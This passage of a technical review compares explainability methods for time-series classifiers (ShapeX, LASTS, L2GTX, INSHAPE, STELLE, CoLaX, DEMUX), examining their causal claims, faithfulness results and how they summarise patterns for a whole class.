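Equal-length segments are a fairer comparison because they also keep stretches of the series intact. Huang and colleagues tried them on two datasets, and ShapeX did better. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of dividing a series, using five datasets and four classifiers, and found that equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than more elaborate ones. The number of segments mattered more than the method of division. These findings are a good reason to repeat the ShapeX comparison on more than two datasets. They don't contradict the ShapeX result, because none of the eight methods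 selects segments for their connection to a class.

### What is causal about the scores

Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that ShapeX reveals "causal relationships instead of just correlations". Their formal claim is narrower. They equate the Shapley value with a "model-level" conditional average treatment effect, where the treatment is keeping a segment instead of masking it and the outcome is the output of *f*.

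The claim is correct in this sense, provided that the calculation covers all combinations. Masking a segment is an intervention on the input, and *f* is a fixed function, so only the masking can have changed the output. The proof is mostly a substitution of definitions. The same reasoning applies to any method that alters the input and records the output, including those that mask individual time steps, so it doesn't show that shapelets make an explanation more causal.

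Huang and colleagues also make too strong an assumption, that a segment's effect doesn't depend on which other segments are masked. This fails in the example where either segment is enough, because restoring the dip adds 0.7 if the peak is masked and nothing if it isn't. The proof works without the assumption, because it only requires that the set of segments kept determines the output.

The claim also applies only to straight-line masking. Filling the segment in another way could give a different effect, and the masked series may be unlike anything in *f*'s training data.

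Flattening a QRS complex in a recording shows how the classifier reacts, but not what causes atrial fibrillation. Huang and colleagues blur this distinction in a case study on outlines of finger bones. ShapeX highlights steps 40 to 60, where the growth plate appears, and they call this region the true biomechanical determinant of the class labels. This is plausible, but the masking experiment can only show that the classifier responds to the region.

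### True labels or predictions

The classification term in ShapeX's loss uses the dataset's labels, not the predictions of *f*, so the segments reflect patterns in the data. Their scores measure how much each segment changes the prediction of *f*.

This improves on a list of class-shapelets, because a segment that *f* doesn't use should score near zero. But if *f* relies on something that the shapelets don't capture, no segment will cover it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in CoLaX, which also trains its shapelets independently of the black box. They examined ShapeX's shapelets for the ECG5000 heartbeats and found that the shapelets matched mainly in the last ten of the 140 steps, where resizing the recordings may have left artefacts. Those steps could help predict the labels even if a particular classifier doesn't use them.

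The loss does not tie a shapelet to one class. Huang and colleagues describe learned shapelets as typically not class-specific in the paper, but call them "class-specific" in the code's documentation.

### From single series to a class

ShapeX scores one series at a time, but one could average its scores over a class. Let *D*<sub>c</sub> be the held-out series that *f* assigns to class *c*. The average effect of shapelet *n* on the probability of that class is

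$$\bar{\phi}_{c,n} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{X \in D_c}\phi_n(X)$$

where *φ*<sub>n</sub>(*X*) is zero if the shapelet doesn't match. Grouping by predicted class keeps the misclassified series in the class that *f* gave them, so the average describes the classifier. It should also be an average per shapelet, not per time step, because the same pattern can occur at different positions.

Shapelets with the same average effect can behave very differently. One that matches 10 of 100 series and raises the probability by 0.60 each time has an average effect of 0.06 over all 100 series, the same as one that matches every series and raises it by 0.06. Reporting how often a shapelet matches and its mean effect when it does would distinguish the two.

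The sign of each score also matters. If a spike raises the probability by 0.4 in half the series and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 0.4. Plotting the individual scores would show the two groups, which might be patients at rest and patients exercising.

Huang and colleagues publish saliency maps for single series and averaged benchmark results, but not the average effects for each shapelet and class. Zhang and colleagues also explain one series at a time. Other researchers have combined different kinds of subsequence explanations across groups of series, but published class averages of ShapeX's scores are hard to find.

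## Class-level patterns drawn from the model's own behaviour

A class-level explanation can also start from the classifier's predictions. One approach explains many predictions separately and merges the results for each class. Another builds a classifier that must decide using patterns people can inspect. In both cases the patterns can change when the classifier changes, whereas the list of class-shapelets stays the same.

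### Rules about what a series contains and lacks

LASTS, the earlier system from Spinnato and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time by finding subsequences whose presence or absence affects it. For a series *x*, it works as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and then reconstructs it, reduces *x* to between 2 and 32 numbers, depending on the dataset.
2. LASTS makes 10,000 random changes to these numbers, reconstructs the corresponding series and queries *f*. It repeats this with smaller and smaller changes until no series gets a different prediction, then takes the closest one that did.
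3. It generates 500 series around this counterfactual, where the prediction is about to change, and labels them with *f*.
4. It extracts subsequences that separate the labels and fits a decision tree to their presence and absence.
5. The branch that *x* follows is the explanation. A similar branch with a different outcome shows what would have to change.

In one example, ROCKET labels a hand movement from Libras "face-up curve". The rule for this label requires three subsequences to be present and a fourth, a low dip in the middle of one channel, to be absent. If the dip is present along with the other three, the label becomes "horizontal wavy". A list of class-shapelets cannot show that a missing pattern led to a prediction.

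On 15 datasets with ROCKET as the black box, the rules had an average precision of 0.91 to 1.00 and a coverage of 0.26 to 0.50. LASTS calculates coverage over artificial series with balanced labels, so with two classes a perfect rule would cover 50%. On ECG200, the rules cover 43% of the artificial series with a precision of 0.99, so they cover about 85% of the series that share the label of *x*. The rules for the opposite label cover just 2%. They describe one narrow way to get that label, so a reader learns little from them about the other class in general.

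Spinnato and colleagues also fitted a single shapelet tree to each whole training set. It agreed with a ResNet on 69% of the ECG200 series and 75% of the Coffee series, while the local trees agreed on 100% of both. The comparison favours the local trees, because each one only has to label the series it was built around. The low figures still matter for class-level explanations, because a short set of shapelet rules may imitate a deep network poorly over a whole dataset.

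The version of LASTS that Spinnato and colleagues recommend replaces shapelets with strings of symbols that stand for average heights, mainly because these are faster to find and slightly more faithful. LASTS ignores repeated occurrences of a pattern. It also doesn't combine its rules into a description of the whole classifier, which its designers left for future work.

### Merging local explanations into a class summary

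L2GTX does combine local explanations, but it builds them from simpler parts than shapelets. Mekonnen and colleagues describe a series by its events, which are rising stretches, falling stretches, peaks and troughs. The method has five steps:

1. Sample 15 series per class, or 30 for larger datasets. For each one, create altered copies by disturbing random segments, and query *f* on every copy. Group similar events in the copies, then fit a linear model that predicts the output of *f* from the number of events in each group. The coefficients are the importance scores.
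2. Merge similar groups across series and add up their scores.
3. Calculate the overall importance of each merged group.
4. Choose a limited number of series that between them contain the most important groups.
5. For each group, report the average time of its events, along with the duration of the trends or the height of the peaks and troughs.

An entry in the result might be "a peak of height 1.8 ± 0.2 at step 40 ± 3", next to a bar showing its relative importance to the class.

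The third step uses the formula

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |M_{i,j}|}$$

where *M*<sub>i,j</sub> is the score of group *j* in series *i*. Because of the absolute value, an event that raises the output in half the series and lowers it in the other half can rank as high as one that always raises it. The fourth step, as printed, counts a group as present only where its score is positive. An event that always counts against a class could therefore be very important and still never reach the summary. That would hide exactly the kind of evidence that LASTS expresses as an absent pattern.

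To measure faithfulness, Mekonnen and colleagues use *R*², the share of the variation in the network's output that a local linear model reproduces, averaged over the chosen series. They tested an FCN and an LSTM-FCN, which adds a recurrent branch, on six univariate datasets:

| Dataset | *R*², FCN | *R*², LSTM-FCN |
|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GunPoint | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coffee | 0.68 | 0.61 |
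| FordA | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FordB | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CBF (artificial shapes) | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The linear models do not explain between a sixth and half of the variation in the classifiers' output, even in the neighbourhood of a single series. On CBF, the LSTM-FCN classifies every test series correctly, but its local explanations explain only half of the variation in its output.

The paper calls this average "global faithfulness" and reports that it hardly changes however strongly L2GTX merges the groups. But the linear models are fixed before merging begins, so merging can affect their average *R*² only by changing which series L2GTX chooses. Suppose there are 100 groups of rising stretches. L2GTX would stop with about 75 groups at the mildest setting and about six at the strongest. The average *R*² would be nearly the same, even if the six groups combined unrelated events.

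The paper doesn't test the class summary itself, which would require using it to predict the output of *f* on new series. The table provides evidence only about the summary's components, so whether the summary is faithful remains open.

The summaries show differences between classifiers. For Coffee, both networks depend on events between steps 210 and 240, but they give weight to different kinds of event there. Importance is concentrated on high peaks in the robusta class and spread over lower peaks and troughs in the arabica class. Mekonnen and colleagues note that this agrees with chemists' reports on the two spectra. Class-shapelets could show the same region, but they would be identical for both networks.

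However, the reader no longer sees the pattern's shape. "A peak at step 40" could be a sharp spike or a broad hump, and average times and heights may not match any real series. A class-shapelet, by contrast, is a piece of real data that the reader can look for in new recordings.

### Building the selection into the classifier

INSHAPE is itself the classifier, so it doesn't have to imitate a black box. Lee and colleagues designed it to address a weakness of "population-level" shapelets, which are chosen once for the whole dataset. Each one has to suit many series, so it may fit none of them closely. To explain a single series, the usual methods draw each shapelet over its best match, even if that match is poor. The resulting plots can show several overlapping curves that don't follow the series underneath. These methods also choose each shapelet independently, so they can overlook patterns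 that are informative only together.

The criticism applies only partly to class-shapelets. With a sensible occurrence threshold, SETS doesn't mark a pattern where it fits badly. But then a series without any occurrences gets no explanation, and when coverage is low, this can leave most of the class unexplained.

INSHAPE's two networks, one that selects segments and a second that classifies them, train together, with a loss that adds a penalty for every time step kept:

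$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda \times \text{(number of time steps kept)}$$

A segment therefore survives only if it improves the classification enough to pay for its length. To describe a class, Lee and colleagues cluster the kept segments, using a distance that can stretch or compress time so that segments of different lengths can share a cluster. If *u*<sub>c,k</sub> is the number of segments from class *c* in cluster *k*, the frequency of that pattern in the class is

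$$\bar{u}_{c,k} = \frac{u_{c,k}}{\sum_{k'} u_{c,k'}}$$

This frequency is a share of segments, not series, so it doesn't measure coverage of the class. If a class has 100 series and INSHAPE keeps 240 segments from them, a frequency of 0.3 means 72 segments. These could come from 72 different series or from 36 series with two each.

The best evidence for the criticism is the accuracy INSHAPE lost on 18 datasets when cluster centres replaced the kept segments. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the loss must come from the replacement. However, the second network had apparently not been trained on cluster centres, which may explain some of the loss. Even with the centres, INSHAPE was more accurate than the six other shapelet methods, which averaged between 0.65 and 0.79 on these datasets.

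The advantage nearly disappears on multivariate data. Across 30 datasets, INSHAPE has an average accuracy of 0.743, compared with 0.728 for SBM, and their average ranks are almost the same.

INSHAPE shows exactly which segments the second network received, but not how that network, normally an opaque InceptionTime model, used them. When Lee and colleagues swapped it for two other deep networks, average accuracy on the 18 datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.82 and 0.79, so accuracy depends on the choice of network as well as the segments. INSHAPE also can't explain a classifier that someone has already trained; they would have to replace that classifier with INSHAPE.

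### Formulas that hold in one class

The filter that defines class-shapelets closely resembles one used in formal logic. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces STELLE, a classifier that works with formulas in signal temporal logic, a language engineers use to specify how a signal should behave over time. A typical formula is "the second channel reaches at least 1.84 at some point between steps 12 and 19".

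Each formula has a robustness, the margin by which it is true or false. For a formula that requires the highest value in a window to exceed 1.84, the robustness is 0.66 if that value is 2.50 and −0.34 if it is 1.50. STELLE generates a varied set of formulas at random, calculates how unusual each robustness value is compared with the other classes, and passes the results to a small neural network.

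To describe a class *c*, STELLE first explains each of its training series by the formulas that contribute most to the network's output. It then checks how well each formula *φ* sets the class apart. A formula distinguishes a series *x* of class *c* if its robustness *ρ* lies outside the whole range found in the other classes:

$$\rho(\varphi,x) \notin \Big[\min_{x' \notin c}\rho(\varphi,x'),\ \max_{x' \notin c}\rho(\varphi,x')\Big]$$

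Finally, it looks for the shortest set of formulas that together distinguish all or most of the series in the class, and joins them with "or".

The same check works with matching distances. In the earlier ten-series example, the class B series lie between 1.2 and 2.8 from the candidate. Four of the five A series, at 0.0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, fall outside this range, and the fifth, at 2.1, falls inside it. The candidate distinguishes those four without an occurrence threshold. An A series at 3.5 would also pass the check, because it is further from the candidate than any B series, so the absence of a pattern can count as distinctive too. Choosing a small set that covers the class also avoids the repetition in SETS's list.

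Ferfoglia and colleagues tested the class formulas on three datasets:

| Dataset | Series of the class that satisfy its formula | Series of other classes that satisfy it | Average length in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERing (hand gestures) | 67% | 1.3% | 9 |
| Epilepsy (movement sensors) | 75% | 6.1% | 102 |
| BasicMotions | 50% | 2.5% | 30 |

The middle column gives a rare measurement of how exclusivity holds up. STELLE selected the formulas for separating each class completely in the training data, but some series from other classes satisfied them anyway. Each condition joined with "or" brings its own false matches, which may be why the longest formulas have the most. (The paper also lists an overall score for each dataset that doesn't fit these figures. For BasicMotions, whose four classes are equally large, its formula should give about 86%, but the paper reports 61%.)

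The published formula for one ERing class, for example, has three alternatives. The first is the condition on the second channel quoted above. The second, as printed, adds a requirement on the third channel to that condition, so any series that satisfies it already satisfies the first. The third requires the fourth channel to stay above 1.57 from step 20 to step 22 and to drop below −0.05 at some later step. The formula is precise and a program can check it, but it takes effort to picture, and a formula with 102 symbols is hardly an explanation.

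Unlike a z-normalised shapelet, a formula can refer to the height of a signal, but it is less suited to complicated shapes, which would need a condition for nearly every point.

Readability also reduces accuracy. Over ten multivariate datasets, STELLE averages 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the shapelet transform classifier. Half of this gap comes from one dataset, EthanolConcentration, where STELLE scores 0.32 and the shapelet transform classifier scores 0.82.

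STELLE builds its class formulas from the true labels of the training series, not from its own predictions. Ferfoglia and colleagues chose this so that the formulas would reflect the classes themselves without the model's biases, but someone checking a model for shortcuts wants to see those biases. The network influences which formulas are available for selection, so the result depends on the model more than class-shapelets do. It could still omit a mistake that the network makes consistently.

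### The same pattern in a different series

All these class summaries assume that a pattern has roughly the same effect wherever it occurs. Zhang and colleagues dispute this in their work on CoLaX. For example, the earlier classifier predicts A only for series with both a bump and a high mean, so adding a bump changes the prediction to A when the baseline is 1 but not when it is 0. An average importance score for the bump would hide this condition.

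CoLaX keeps the learned patterns and Shapley scores of ShapeX but adds a network that summarises the whole series. The summary adjusts how strongly each pattern counts as present:

$$A^{ctx}_{t,k} = w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1+\alpha c_t)$$

Here *A*<sub>t,k</sub> is the match between pattern *k* and the series at step *t*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network gives the pattern in this series. The last factor increases the match at steps that resemble one of several typical backgrounds. Suppose a pattern has a match of 0.8 in two series, the threshold is 0.5, and the last factor is 1. If the weight is 0.9 in the first series, the adjusted match is 0.72, so the stretch becomes a segment. If the weight is 0.2 in the second, the adjusted match is 0.16, and CoLaX ignores the stretch. CoLaX therefore uses context to choose which stretches to test, but takes their scores only from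 the black box.

The main evidence is the gain in AUPRC over fixed weights on the synthetic datasets, but the average hides large differences between them:

| Dataset | Weights that depend on the series | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Motif count, equal height | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Motif count, taller motifs | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Motif type, equal height | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Motif type, taller motifs | 0.92 | 0.82 |

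The first dataset accounts for about two thirds of the average improvement. Context matters in this dataset because the class depends on the number of motifs, so one motif's contribution depends on whether others are present.

Another of the paper's experiments makes context look more important than it is. Removing the whole-series network lowered AUPRC on "motif type, equal height" by 67%, to about 0.24. But the version with fixed weights also lacks that network and scores 0.66, so most of the loss on this dataset comes from having no weights at all, and only a little from ignoring the rest of the series.

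The evidence from the real heart recordings is weak. CoLaX has a slightly higher AUPRC than ShapeX, but lower average precision over all cut-offs (0.77 against 0.84) and lower average recall (0.67 against 0.70).

AUPRC also measures only whether CoLaX highlights the inserted motifs. It doesn't show that the black box responds differently to the same motif in different series. One could test that by inserting one motif into series with different backgrounds and comparing the change in the output of *f*. The objection is valid for some classifiers, as the bump example shows, but how often real classifiers behave this way is an open question.

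Class-level results should come with a breakdown. For example, a report can give a class-shapelet's flip rate separately for series with high and low baselines, or for patients at rest and during exercise. If the rates are similar, one statement about the class is enough.

### Removing what the classes share

An earlier saliency method also explains a class by what sets it apart. Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier choosing between cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Fur is evidence of an animal but doesn't favour any of the four, so highlighting it doesn't explain the classifier's choice.

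DEMUX learns a saliency map for every class at the same time by replacing parts of a series with values from other series and observing the classifier's output. It then lowers the scores of time steps that also matter for other classes, especially classes to which the classifier gives a high probability. The final map shows what is specific to the predicted class.

On five datasets with a three-layer fully connected network, DEMUX's maps for different classes overlapped by 0.2–4.3%, compared with 30–38% for LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model around one prediction. DEMUX penalises overlap during training, so low overlap is expected. A better test is whether adding or removing the highest-scoring steps changes the prediction. On this test, where the best possible score is 1, DEMUX scored highest or tied for highest among ten methods on four of the five datasets. With a recurrent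 network, it scored 0.25 on one dataset, while the best method scored 0.92.

Discarding what the classes share can also remove the evidence that distinguishes them. If two classes have a step in the same place, tall in one and low in the other, the classifier must use that part of the series to recognise either class. DEMUX could lower that part's score because it matters for both classes, and a z-normalised search for class-shapelets would discard the step because its shape occurs in both.

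### Three tests

A method that answers the original question should query the model, describe a whole class, and show a real pattern together with its location.

| Method | Does it query the model? | Does it describe a whole class? | Does it show a real pattern with its location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-shapelets | No | Yes | Yes, if the plot marks actual occurrences |
| L2GTX | Yes | Yes | No, only average times, durations and heights |
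| LASTS | Yes | No | Partly, since the patterns come from artificial series |
| INSHAPE | It is the model | Yes | Yes for one series, but class patterns are cluster centres |
| STELLE | It is the model, but true labels select the class formulas | Yes | No, only conditions and time windows |
| CoLaX | Yes, for the scores | No | Yes, in the series it explains |
| DEMUX | Yes | No | It shows the location but no reusable pattern |

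INSHAPE comes closest to passing all three tests, and plotting the real segment nearest to each cluster centre could improve it, but it can explain only its own predictions. None of these methods passes all three tests for an existing classifier, so the practical choice is to combine two of them. L2GTX can narrow down where a classifier is sensitive, and class-shapelets can supply real patterns from that region. For the two Coffee networks, that would mean searching for class-shapelets between steps 210 and 240, then inserting and removing each one to see which network's output changes.
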